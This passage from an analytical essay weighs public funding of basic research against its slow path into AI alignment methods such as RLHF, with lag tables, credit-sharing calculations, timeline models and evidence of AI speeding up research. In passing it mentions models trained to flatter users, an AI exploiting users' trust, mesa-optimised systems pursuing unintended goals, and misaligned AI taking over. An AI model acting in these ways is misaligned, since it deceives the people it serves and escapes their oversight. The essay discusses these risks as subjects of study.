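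When Congress asked the National Academies how to assess the economic return on research, their committee advised against concentrating on that return. According to Social Science Space's *Academic Funding*, the committee recommended building a world-class community of basic researchers and expected the economic benefits to follow. A committee of researchers had an obvious interest in that answer, though the difficulties with sales figures give it some support. The National Academies have also made the more practical suggestion of designing a funding programme's evaluation before the programme starts. For instance, a funder that assigned some of its grants by lottery would not have to search afterwards for cases where chance had decided who was funded.

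### Longer and more tolerant grants

Barto credited part of his success to years of freedom with few demands. In 2011 Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested whether such freedom leads to more original work. They studied scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organisation that supports people instead of specific projects. It appointed them for five years, usually renewed them at least once even if early work had failed, and let them change direction. The study compared these scientists with winners of prestigious early-career awards who relied on NIH grants, which were shorter and tied to a proposed project.

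After adjusting for differences in earlier records, the researchers found that the institute's scientists published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers that ranked among the top 1% by citations. The scientists also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones. This is consistent with taking greater risks, and makes it less likely that the institute had simply picked scientists who were about to do well at everything.

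Selection could still explain part of the result, because the institute's judges may have seen promise that a publication record does not show. The institute also gave its scientists more money and prestige along with more time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of tolerance. All of these scientists were already among the best in their field, and the same terms might do less for an average scientist or for a new doctoral graduate like Barto in 1977.

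### When the aim is safety

All of these methods require something to count. Patents and sales show that a company found an idea useful, which may have little to do with safety. RLHF helped to make ChatGPT a product that people wanted to use, so a study of sales would find an enormous return on the research behind it, even if the training had mainly taught the model to flatter its users. A count of patents would miss much of the research, because many alignment methods are formulas and training procedures that their inventors published rather than patented.

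The benefit of preventing accidents is also very hard to observe. Suppose research cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe rises from about 90% to 95%. The most likely history is the same in both cases, so a funder looking back could not tell whether the research had worked. Azoulay and colleagues could detect the effect of NIH windfalls because patents are common and they had 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year to compare. Nobody can make a similar comparison for a programme of safety research, because there is only one world to observe.

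Sales figures also leave out the people most affected. Someone harmed by an AI system's cyberattack may never have bought anything from its developer, and the harm would not reduce the recorded return on the research that made the system useful.

Evaluators could count something more frequent than catastrophes, such as the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. If a funder gave enough similar grants, evaluators could use that measure to compare projects that narrowly won money with those that narrowly missed it. But a good score can be misleading, as designers of defences for image classifiers repeatedly discovered, and the comparison would cover only failures that researchers already know how to test for.

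## How much the lineage proves about public funding

Nobody can count the accidents that safety research has prevented, so the case for public funding relies on history. Governments funded an idea that helped to train a chatbot decades later. The delay is part of the argument, because few companies would pay for research that takes 65 years to become useful.

### How long the ideas took

How long an idea took to reach alignment depends on where its history starts. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) traces the problem of inferring goals from behaviour to a 1964 paper by Kalman, 34 years before Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning. For each idea, the table gives a recent starting point and an older one, and the number of years from each to the idea's earliest confirmed use in alignment.

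| Idea | First alignment use | Recent start | Lag | Older start | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for preferences | Christiano, 2017 | Bradley and Terry, 1952 | 65 | Zermelo, 1929 | 88 |
| Policy gradient | Christiano, 2017 | Williams's REINFORCE, 1992 | 25 | Williams's technical report, 1986 | 31 |
| Training on people's judgements of behaviour | Christiano, 2017 | Akrour, 2011 | 6 | TAMER, 2009 | 8 |
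| Limit on each policy update | Christiano, 2017 | TRPO, 2015 | 2 | None traced | – |
| Penalty for drift | Ziegler, 2019 | *Sequence Tutor*, 2016 | 3 | Todorov, 2007 | 12 |
| Inferring goals from behaviour | Hadfield-Menell, 2016 | Russell, 1998 | 18 | Kalman, 1964 | 52 |
| Training against the worst case | *HarmBench*, 2024 | Szegedy, 2013 | 11 | Wald, 1945 | 79 |
| Direct and indirect effects | Vig, 2020 | Pearl, 2001 | 19 | Wright, 1921 | 99 |
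| Proof that a program meets its specification | None among the main methods by 2026 | Hoare, 1969 | Over 57 | Floyd, 1967 | Over 59 |

For the eight ideas that reached alignment, the median lag is 14.5 years from the recent starting points and 41.5 from the older ones, counting trust-region policy optimization (TRPO) as two years in both cases. Depending on the starting points chosen, the same record can therefore be used to argue that science needs patience or that it produces quick results. The older starting points also tend to have looser links to the final method, as with Wald's rule for cautious decisions, which is only distantly related to training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests.

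These medians leave out ideas that have not yet been put to use, such as the one in the last row. If formal proof becomes a main alignment method in 2040, its lag from Hoare's paper will be 71 years, and the median will rise.

A long lag between research and its use in alignment is also poor evidence that the funder was patient, because the Department of Agriculture got its taste tests almost at once. Public funders also paid for some of the quickest steps in the lineage, including Akrour's work and TRPO.

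### Programmes that left little behind

Tracing RLHF's history backwards turns up only research that led to RLHF. It leaves out Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the country's trade ministry launched in 1982 to build a new kind of computer for AI, one that would reason by logical inference and run many steps in parallel. The project aimed at intelligent machines far more directly than the roast pork study in RLHF's lineage did, but it appears in none of the documented lineages of today's alignment methods.

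Logic-based machine ethics came closer still to the aims of alignment. Researchers in this field tried to write moral rules in formal logic so that a machine could work out whether an action was permitted before taking it. RLHF instead learned from people's choices, without stating any rules. Developers now give language models written principles in ordinary prose, but it is unconfirmed whether these borrow from the logical work, or how much of that work governments paid for.

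These examples are as hand-picked as the successes, so they don't show that programmes with a direct aim usually fail. A fair test needs a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew the results. An evaluator could take every computing grant that a government made in 1985 and trace what came of each one, much as Li and colleagues did with medical grants. It is not confirmed that anyone has done such a study of alignment.

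Even a high public share among the ancestors would be hard to interpret without knowing how much comparable research governments funded. Public money reached five of the eight recent starting points in the table, counting Bradley and Terry's, for which public funding is only probable. If governments were paying for about 60% of comparable research at the time, chance alone would produce about five out of eight. The National Research Council put the government's share of funding for computing before 1960 at about three-quarters. At that rate, the expected number would be six, but eight ideas are far too few to tell whether five is unusually low.

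The list of failures may also change. In the 1980s, an evaluator could reasonably have counted Barto and Sutton's project as a failure because so few people cited their work.

### Whether someone else would have had the idea

Several of these ideas had more than one inventor. Zermelo derived the Bradley–Terry formula decades before Bradley and Terry, two groups published the policy gradient theorem at the same conference, and two other groups discovered adversarial attacks on neural networks in 2013. Critch and Krueger give another example from research on cooperation between people and robots. In 2015, Javdani and colleagues had a robot treat a person's actions as evidence of what the person wanted while working with them towards the same goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning at about the same time.

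When two people invent an idea independently, the world would probably have had it even without one of them, but it is hard to tell how much later. If Bradley and Terry had never met, a statistician might have found Zermelo's paper in 1955 or in 1985. In this case, a 30-year delay would have mattered little to alignment, because nobody needed the formula for that purpose until 2017.

When two groups invent the same method independently, both may have had public money. The university group behind the policy gradient theorem had it, and so did the American and French groups that each invented a version of model checking, if salaries at state institutions count. Losing one grant might therefore have changed nothing, while losing all public funding could have stopped both groups. Independent discovery is much stronger evidence against the claim that a particular grant was necessary than against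 the claim that public funding as a whole was.

Company laboratories are a better test of whether public money was needed. IBM employed Samuel, and four AT&T employees wrote one of the two policy gradient papers. But Sutton had learned the subject on an Air Force project before he joined AT&T, so his later work for companies doesn't show what they would have achieved without that project. Samuel's checkers program is better evidence of what a company could do without public money, and IBM did not build on it. The Massachusetts project remains the best candidate for public research that nobody else would have done soon, because it revived a subject that others had dropped.

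### Sharing the credit

Suppose RLHF needed a formula for preferences, a reinforcement learning algorithm and a pretrained language model. The people behind each could claim full credit for RLHF because it would not exist without their contribution, but their claims would add up to 300%.

The Shapley value, a rule from the mathematics of cooperation, avoids this by averaging the credit each part gets over every order in which the parts could arrive. In each order, the part that completes the set gets all the credit. With three necessary parts, each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

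Adding a substitute for the Bradley–Terry formula to the calculation cuts the formula's share from 33% to 8%. Thurstone's model gives nearly the same probabilities, so a reward model could probably have used it instead. With four parts there are 24 possible orders, and the Bradley–Terry formula completes the set only when the algorithm and the language model come before it and Thurstone's model comes after it, which happens in 2 of the 24. Thurstone's model also gets 8%, and the algorithm and the language model get 42% each.

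Bradley and Terry's equation is the best-documented link in this history, but it may deserve one of the smaller shares of the credit, because developers could have managed without it. It is harder to name a substitute for the large pretrained models, which companies built at great expense, or for the work of turning Akrour's method into one that could train a neural network.

The result depends on what counts as a part. Splitting "reinforcement learning" into temporal-difference learning, policy gradients and limits on each update would raise its combined share, and adding the makers of computer chips to the list would lower every other share. This kind of calculation can show which assumptions a claimed public share of the credit depends on, but not what the true share is.

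### Leech's estimate for academia

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech estimated how much ordinary academic research helps with AI safety, whether or not it was meant to. He compared this contribution with that of the small community of dedicated safety researchers, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He defined safety as anything that helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's.

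Leech wrote the relevant share of academic AI research as

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of research that makes AI more capable, and S is the share on the safety of current systems. CS is the fraction of capability research that also helps with current safety, and SL is the fraction of current safety research that also helps with the long-term problem. The first term covers useful by-products of capability research, and the second covers current safety research that remains useful later.

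The following values are illustrations, not Leech's. If C is 90%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are both 10%, then

SR = (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.009 + 0.005 = 1.4%

Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academics worked on AI, so 1.4% is about 1,180 to 1,440 people. He assumed that their work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, which makes them equivalent to 235 to 288 dedicated researchers. For comparison, one review of the field's output in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism community.

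Under these assumptions, academia contributes more than twice as much as the dedicated group. But SL appears in both terms, so if it is 1% instead of 10%, the academic total falls to between 24 and 29, about a quarter of the dedicated group's total. The field is so large that a small change in a guessed percentage can reverse the conclusion. Leech was confident that academia's contribution was notable, but he was not confident in any of his particular estimates. He thought the total was conservative because it left out companies, the social sciences and the benefits of having senior academics to train students.

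Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied that alignment "probably requires really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else would probably not help much with its core problems. He gave Leech roughly a 30% chance of being about right, and guessed that the dedicated community did 70% of the work, weighted by value. If the 110 researchers did 70%, academia's 30% would equal the work of about 47 of them. With the illustrative 1,180 to 1,440 relevant academics, the discount would have to be 96% or 97% rather than 80%.

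Shlegeris also questioned Leech's examples, which were nine academic contributions from two decades, including TAMER, inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial training. He considered two recent ideas from the dedicated community more significant than any of them. Leech answered that he had listed only the contributions he happened to know, and that he was encouraged that someone with his shallow knowledge could name so many. He agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting people, and said they might disagree partly over how well general skill in AI research transfers to alignment.

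Another commenter doubted that the overlap made safety less neglected. Universities employ many people who study animals, and some of their findings matter for animal welfare, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention.

The history of RLHF partly supports both Leech and Shlegeris. As Leech would expect, researchers with other aims produced the formula, the algorithms and the first methods for learning from comparisons. People who were thinking about alignment then chose those pieces, combined them and tried them on language models, which fits Shlegeris's view. A third commenter proposed a model that fits this record well, in which general research makes every nearby problem easier, but with diminishing returns, and a hard problem outside a field's main interests still needs people working on it directly. However, RLHF was picked as an example after it had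 succeeded, so its history can't show how often unfocused research helps.

### Whether the inherited methods matter for survival

Leech took his list of relevant fields from Critch and Krueger's survey, which describes 29 research directions that could help prevent human extinction. Scientists would pursue many of them for unrelated reasons. Critch and Krueger included directions with possible bad effects, because excluding them would have left "a very empty document", and they describe how each direction might do harm. For example, an AI system that learns people's preferences in detail could satisfy their short-term wishes to win their trust and then exploit it.

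The survey ranks nothing, but in a separate essay Critch scored ten existing areas out of ten for how much further work would help to prevent extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was. These are four of them:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
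| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Critch gave preference learning a low score because he expected companies to use it mainly for products and advertisements that people would click on. He extended the criticism to alignment in general. He argued that a system that does what its user wants is easier to sell, so progress on alignment brings powerful systems into use sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties. One reason he rated interpretability highly was that governments could not reasonably demand transparent systems until researchers had shown that transparency was possible.

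He called the scores entirely subjective, and they concern extinction, not everyday harms such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Still, they show that the usual argument for public funding is incomplete. Even if a grant led directly to RLHF, the argument would also need evidence that RLHF made the world safer.

### Whether RLHF sped up AI

In 2023, Paul Christiano looked back on his own work and recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to remove that obstacle so that people could study harder problems, such as how to supervise a system whose actions are too complicated for anyone to judge. He had no doubt that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, because developers would have needed it once language models became good enough to sell. He thought safety researchers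 made it happen earlier, which left more time for the next steps.

Christiano had named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done the work anyway. One critic found this weak evidence because Schulman also cared about safety and worked at the same company. According to the critic, the only other leading laboratory with its own RLHF system when ChatGPT appeared was Anthropic, which was staffed largely by former OpenAI employees. An independent team elsewhere would have been stronger evidence. Still, the earlier French and American work on comparisons makes it likely that someone would eventually have developed RLHF, although it does not show when RLHF would have been applied to language models.

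They also disagreed about how much RLHF had accelerated AI. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that training ChatGPT to converse directly with users and making it easy for many people to try had mattered much more than RLHF. He thought training it only on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

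The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently had not been trained with RLHF and behaved badly enough to embarrass the company. Another participant replied that the chatbot repeated itself in ways other models without RLHF did not, which suggested that its training had simply been poor.

Their estimates moved closer as they compared assumptions. The critic put annual investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano found that plausible. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic said 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly into building general AI. Both estimates are guesses, and both are much shorter than the decades in the lag table. The critic also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race and that more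 competitors could make regulation harder, which is difficult to express in weeks.

### Capability spillover

This side effect is an example of capability spillover, in which safety research also makes AI more powerful or more profitable. Lambert credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's success and reports that training on preferences also slightly improves a model's ability. *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (2025) makes the stronger claim that RLHF amplifies a model's reasoning.

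The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen considers spillover a reason to rethink alignment as a goal. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the main danger is the power that advanced AI will give people, even if the AI never escapes their control. He describes alignment as safety that the market supplies, because customers want well-behaved products and companies pay to make them so. These products then attract more money to AI. Militaries and criminals can also adapt alignment techniques. Nielsen does not want unaligned AI, but he thinks researchers have mistaken one part of safety for the whole, and would rather see more work on public institutions and defences.

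*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly concludes that some current techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It proposes looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving users fine control over a system's behaviour. It also recommends that alignment papers assess how malicious users could exploit the work.

Christiano's main reply to such arguments was that refusing to make AI do what people want is a poor way to slow its progress. People would underestimate what the models could do, and progress would be more abrupt once somebody fixed the problem. He also expected safety researchers to account for only a small part of progress, because they are few and are not trying to speed it up. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI company Conjecture, is stricter about safety work that advances capabilities. It argues that companies already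 have strong reasons to advance capabilities and few people have time to dispute claims that such work helps alignment, so those claims should meet a higher standard of evidence.

Measurements confirm that safety and capability are hard to separate, but they don't settle who is right. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of standard ability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely safety test results correlated with it. A correlation of 100% means the two rank the models in the same order, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

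| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Quality of conversation, as a guide to human preferences | 78.7% |
| People's votes between two chatbots | 62.1% |
| Ethical behaviour in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Resistance to flattering the user | −66.8% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, the conversation test measures ability as much as they do, so a company could train a larger model and present its better score as progress on safety. Resistance to flattery got worse as models improved, which makes it a more useful target for safety research.

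These correlations compare finished models, so they can't show how much any piece of safety research added to capability. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Spillover is clearest in the algorithms. Developers use policy gradients both to make a model polite and to make it better at mathematics and programming, so a funder who takes credit for the first use has to accept responsibility for the second.

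### What private money produced

Private funders started later and with much less money. Leech cites a 2018 estimate that put spending on AI safety at $9.09 million, though the estimate excluded people who worked on subjects such as verification for other reasons. The review of 2019 found about 50 paper-length pieces of research. Much of the dedicated community's output was theory. Examples include debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, and mesa-optimisation, the possibility that a trained system develops a different goal from the one its developers trained it to pursue.

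Companies' practical results are easier to see. OpenAI and DeepMind produced RLHF in its modern form, and Anthropic developed training on written principles and the filters that guard its models. ChatGPT came only five years after Christiano's first paper on RLHF. No academic group is known to have taken a method so quickly from simulated robots to a product with millions of users, but few could have afforded to do so.

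People disagree about how much universities have contributed to interpretability. One participant in a discussion of the online essay *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress in working out what happens inside networks. The essay's author replied that SHAP and LIME, two widely used tools for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. Neither counted papers or money. Companies and universities have both contributed to causal methods as well. Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a large commercial model, while researchers with university support developed much of the theory for testing such explanations.

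Comparing public and private funding by results per dollar would unfairly favor private funding. Private money paid for the last few years of work, after military agencies had already paid for TRPO. The comparison would also understate the return on public money if it included the cost of decades of research that also served chip design, medicine and food testing.

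## Whether to fund foundations when advanced AI may come soon

Private funders could move quickly because much of the groundwork already existed. New groundwork that a government funds today may come too late. Williams's policy gradient was first used in an alignment method after 25 years, and an idea that takes that long will not help if people need it in five.

### A race between two dates

A simple model treats this as a race. Let ℓ be the average lag between an idea's publication and its use in alignment, and let τ be the average time until advanced AI arrives. Assume that neither affects the other and that both follow exponential distributions, so the chance of an arrival in the coming year stays the same however long people have already waited. The probability that the method arrives first is

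P = ∫ (1/ℓ) e^(−t/ℓ) e^(−t/τ) dt = τ / (τ + ℓ)

The integral runs over all future times *t*. The part with ℓ is the probability density of the method arriving at time *t*, and e^(−t/τ) is the chance that advanced AI has not arrived by then.

| Average lag | Advanced AI in 5 years on average | Advanced AI in 15 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1 in 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 years | 50% | 75% |

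The one-in-six chance is less encouraging than it sounds, because it comes mostly from ideas that find a use quickly. Under an exponential distribution with an average lag of 25 years, some ideas find a use almost at once, and those that find one before advanced AI arrives take only about four years on average. If every idea took exactly 25 years, the chance would be e^(−5), or 0.7%.

The model also leaves out ideas that never find a use. If only one project in ten leads to an alignment method, one in six becomes one in sixty. The lag is measured from publication, so it excludes the years of research beforehand. And the model treats a late method as worthless, although it might still help with later systems.

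The answer depends heavily on the forecast. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five. If the arrival time follows an exponential distribution with the same five-year chance, the average wait is 22 years, and an idea with an average lag of 25 years has a 47% chance of arriving before the AI does.

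Ord wrote that in March. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone differs from Ord's, but if it is the one that matters and the average wait is one year, the chance falls to 1 in 26.

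### The case for patience

In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Barto compares research funding to the choice every reinforcement learning system faces between exploiting what it knows, by taking the action that has earned the most reward so far, and exploring, by trying one that might turn out better. He likens applied research to exploitation and basic research to exploration, and argues that funders need a mix of the two, within one agency or across several. A funder that supported only applied research would never have paid anyone to examine Klopf's theory.

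But exploring is worth more when there is more time left to use the results. Suppose a known approach gives 5 units of benefit a year. A new one takes a year to test, and has a 10% chance of giving 10 units a year and a 90% chance of giving nothing. Over *N* years, the known approach gives 5N. Testing the new one and then keeping whichever is better gives 1 + 5.5(N − 1) on average. The two totals are equal at nine years. Testing gives more with 20 years left (105.5 units against 100) and less with five (23 against 25). Short timelines therefore weaken Barto's argument, although in this example a funder who explores by mistake loses little.

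Research also trains people, who can change direction much faster than an idea can be put to use. The Air Force project paid Sutton and another student, Charles Anderson, as research assistants. Anderson's 1986 dissertation combined reinforcement learning with backpropagation, and Barto regards it as the ancestor of today's deep reinforcement learning. A student who starts on learning theory in 2026 could be working on a more urgent problem by 2028, so the training may become useful within a few years even when the student's first results take decades to be applied.

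Ord mainly argues that many slow projects are worth starting because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. He includes foundational research and doctorates among work that takes years to produce results. His example is a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that advanced AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after considering them.

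However, Ord gives different advice to different groups. He thinks people who already work on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects, but that governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for AI that comes early. His argument therefore supports grants for slow projects more strongly for a specialist charity than for a government with no short-term safety programme.

A long wait would also change which research is useful. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote. If advanced AI takes another nine years, it may not resemble today's systems, and work on their particular faults could be obsolete. A general result, such as the theorem that causal abstraction is uninformative if every map is allowed, would be more likely to stay useful.

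Some safety problems will probably remain after the first advanced AI systems are built, since people will also have to align their successors. Whether research funded now would help with those problems depends on whether people can trust the first systems. If the systems are trustworthy, they could do the foundational work themselves, probably faster and more cheaply. If people cannot tell whether they are trustworthy, methods that humans had already developed and understood would be much more valuable, because people could use them without relying on the systems' claims.

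### Using the foundations that already exist

Anyone can use the Bradley–Terry formula or the policy gradient theorem without paying for it, so new funding might achieve more by supporting work that adapts old results than by supporting the search for new ones. Three years after *Sequence Tutor* used a penalty for drift, researchers used it in training language models on human preferences. If the lag averages three years and the timeline averages five, the model gives a result a 62.5% chance of arriving in time, 3.75 times the chance with an average lag of 25 years. A foundational project with the longer lag would have to be almost four times as valuable when it succeeded to be an equally good bet, or 2.2 times as valuable if the timeline averages 15 years.

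One reply is that companies already pay for adaptations that improve their products, so government funding for the same work might only replace private money. This is a good reason for public funders to avoid commercially useful adaptations, but not to avoid adaptation altogether. A company has less reason to publish a way of detecting its own models' failures, for example, or to make a safety tool that works equally well for its rivals.

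The other reply is that some of the necessary foundations may not exist. For example, nobody has specified what makes an answer honest, and engineers can't adapt a proof method to a specification that hasn't been written. The strength of this reply depends on whether safety requires such a specification or whether examples, tests and monitoring will be enough.

### When to do which kind of work

Ord had already written about timing in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that work on a distant risk suffers from nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it was the wrong one, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it much easier. He thought it plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

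Other kinds of work are more valuable early. A change of course saves more effort the sooner it happens. Skills last for the rest of a career, and a researcher who recruits others can multiply the work available later. Ord also included serial depth, which applies when each stage has to wait for the one before, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Only this reason directly favours starting deep research early, and he was least sure of it. His business examples suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

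The history of RLHF looks more like serial depth than those examples do. Christiano and colleagues could not have used TRPO in 2017 without earlier work on policy gradients, which in turn relied on the theory of Markov decision processes. But this history doesn't show how long those stages had to take, because for most of that time nobody was trying to reach RLHF.

Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. With less time than that, nearsightedness is a weaker reason to put off specific research, and training and recruitment have fewer years to pay off.

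A year later, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added an argument for working on early scenarios even if they are unlikely. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it, so an extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. If advanced AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, and each of them will have mattered more. Let S stand for AI that arrives within 20 years and L for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value of extra work aimed at S, compared with extra work aimed at L, is

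v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work it will eventually receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, implying that work on the early scenario was about 3.3 times as valuable, although they thought that scenario much less likely.

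Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work today attracts more work later, so a 1% increase in work now is still a 1% increase when the problem arrives. It replaces the last two terms with the ratio of past work on the two problems, which had a median estimate of 3. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He expected the true answer to fall between the two models.

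The individual guesses varied so much that combining the lowest estimate for each term in the first model gives 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. The estimates are also old, and Cotton-Barratt's early period, which ends in 2035, includes dates that many forecasters now consider likely for advanced AI. His reasoning still suggests that funders should judge long-term projects mainly by the people and attention they attract, and short-term ones by their direct results. By that standard, a foundational grant that trains several students is better than one that buys equipment for a single senior researcher.

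The Center on Long-Term Risk reached a similar conclusion about money in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argues that funders should probably spend more now. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* notes that some work for long timelines also loses value if people postpone it, so a funder cannot simply prepare for short timelines first and long ones later.

### Whether AI shortens the lag

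AI is already speeding up parts of research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This length doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

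Models have also become good at choosing experiments once somebody has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight research tasks, on subjects such as modelling human preferences and training models to resist hostile prompts. Each model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same separate AI system wrote and ran the code for all of them. The study compared each model's work on each task with the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions.

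The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, and they cost about 30 times as much. The models' efficiency in this sense has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has kept doubling only about every 14.6 months, as it has since 2023. The tasks also had quick feedback, which foundational research often lacks.

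AI's effect on overall progress inside companies seems large but is hard to verify. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

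Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's work. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, and researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Because researchers find the easy ideas first, Cotra estimates that they would now have to work around ten times as fast, with a lot of uncertainty.

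The same calculation suggests that AI could speed up some foundational research more than it speeds up model development. Ten times as much labour gives only about 3.2 times as much progress if experiments matter as much as labour, but it could give up to ten times as much in a subject that needs no experiments. Mathematics is the obvious example, because AI systems can already write advanced proofs, and a proof checker can confirm them without a training run. The theory behind formal verification and causal abstraction might benefit too.

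Other measurements are less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, as extrapolated from METR's tests, with what OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

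Choosing what to study has sped up least. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The article attributes this weakness to the limits of reinforcement learning, which works well when a program can check success automatically but is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm. Most decisions about foundational research have this problem. For example, no quick test in 1977 would have picked out Klopf's theory.

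The benchmark *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from language models with papers that researchers later published in 2026. The models were fairly good at finding the directions a field was taking, but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. Using larger groups of models did not close the gap. However, the benchmark scores proposals on how well they match other researchers' work, so a proposal as unfashionable as Barto and Sutton's would also score poorly.

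Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, avoided that problem by having a separate program attempt every experiment that six models proposed. AI judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the paper the models had started from. The models' top choices did better than random picks, but were not shown to do better than the experiment each model had written down first.

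OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's systems can now carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says it is a mistake to assume that AI research is just a series of small steps that each improve a known score (hill-climbing).

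AI may also do little to shorten the largest part of some lags. The Bradley–Terry formula was not used in alignment for 65 years, mainly because nobody was training neural networks on human preferences. A model trained on the old literature could now suggest forgotten results for new problems, but it is unconfirmed whether any alignment method has come about this way.

Even a much shorter lag may not help, because the same systems that speed up safety research also bring advanced AI closer. For example, when Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9. If AI cuts the average lag from 25 years to 12.5 and the average timeline from 5 years to 2.5, the chance of arriving in time is still one in six. The odds improve only if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up AI development, which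 depends largely on how much computing power and staff time people give to each.

### Public programmes for safety

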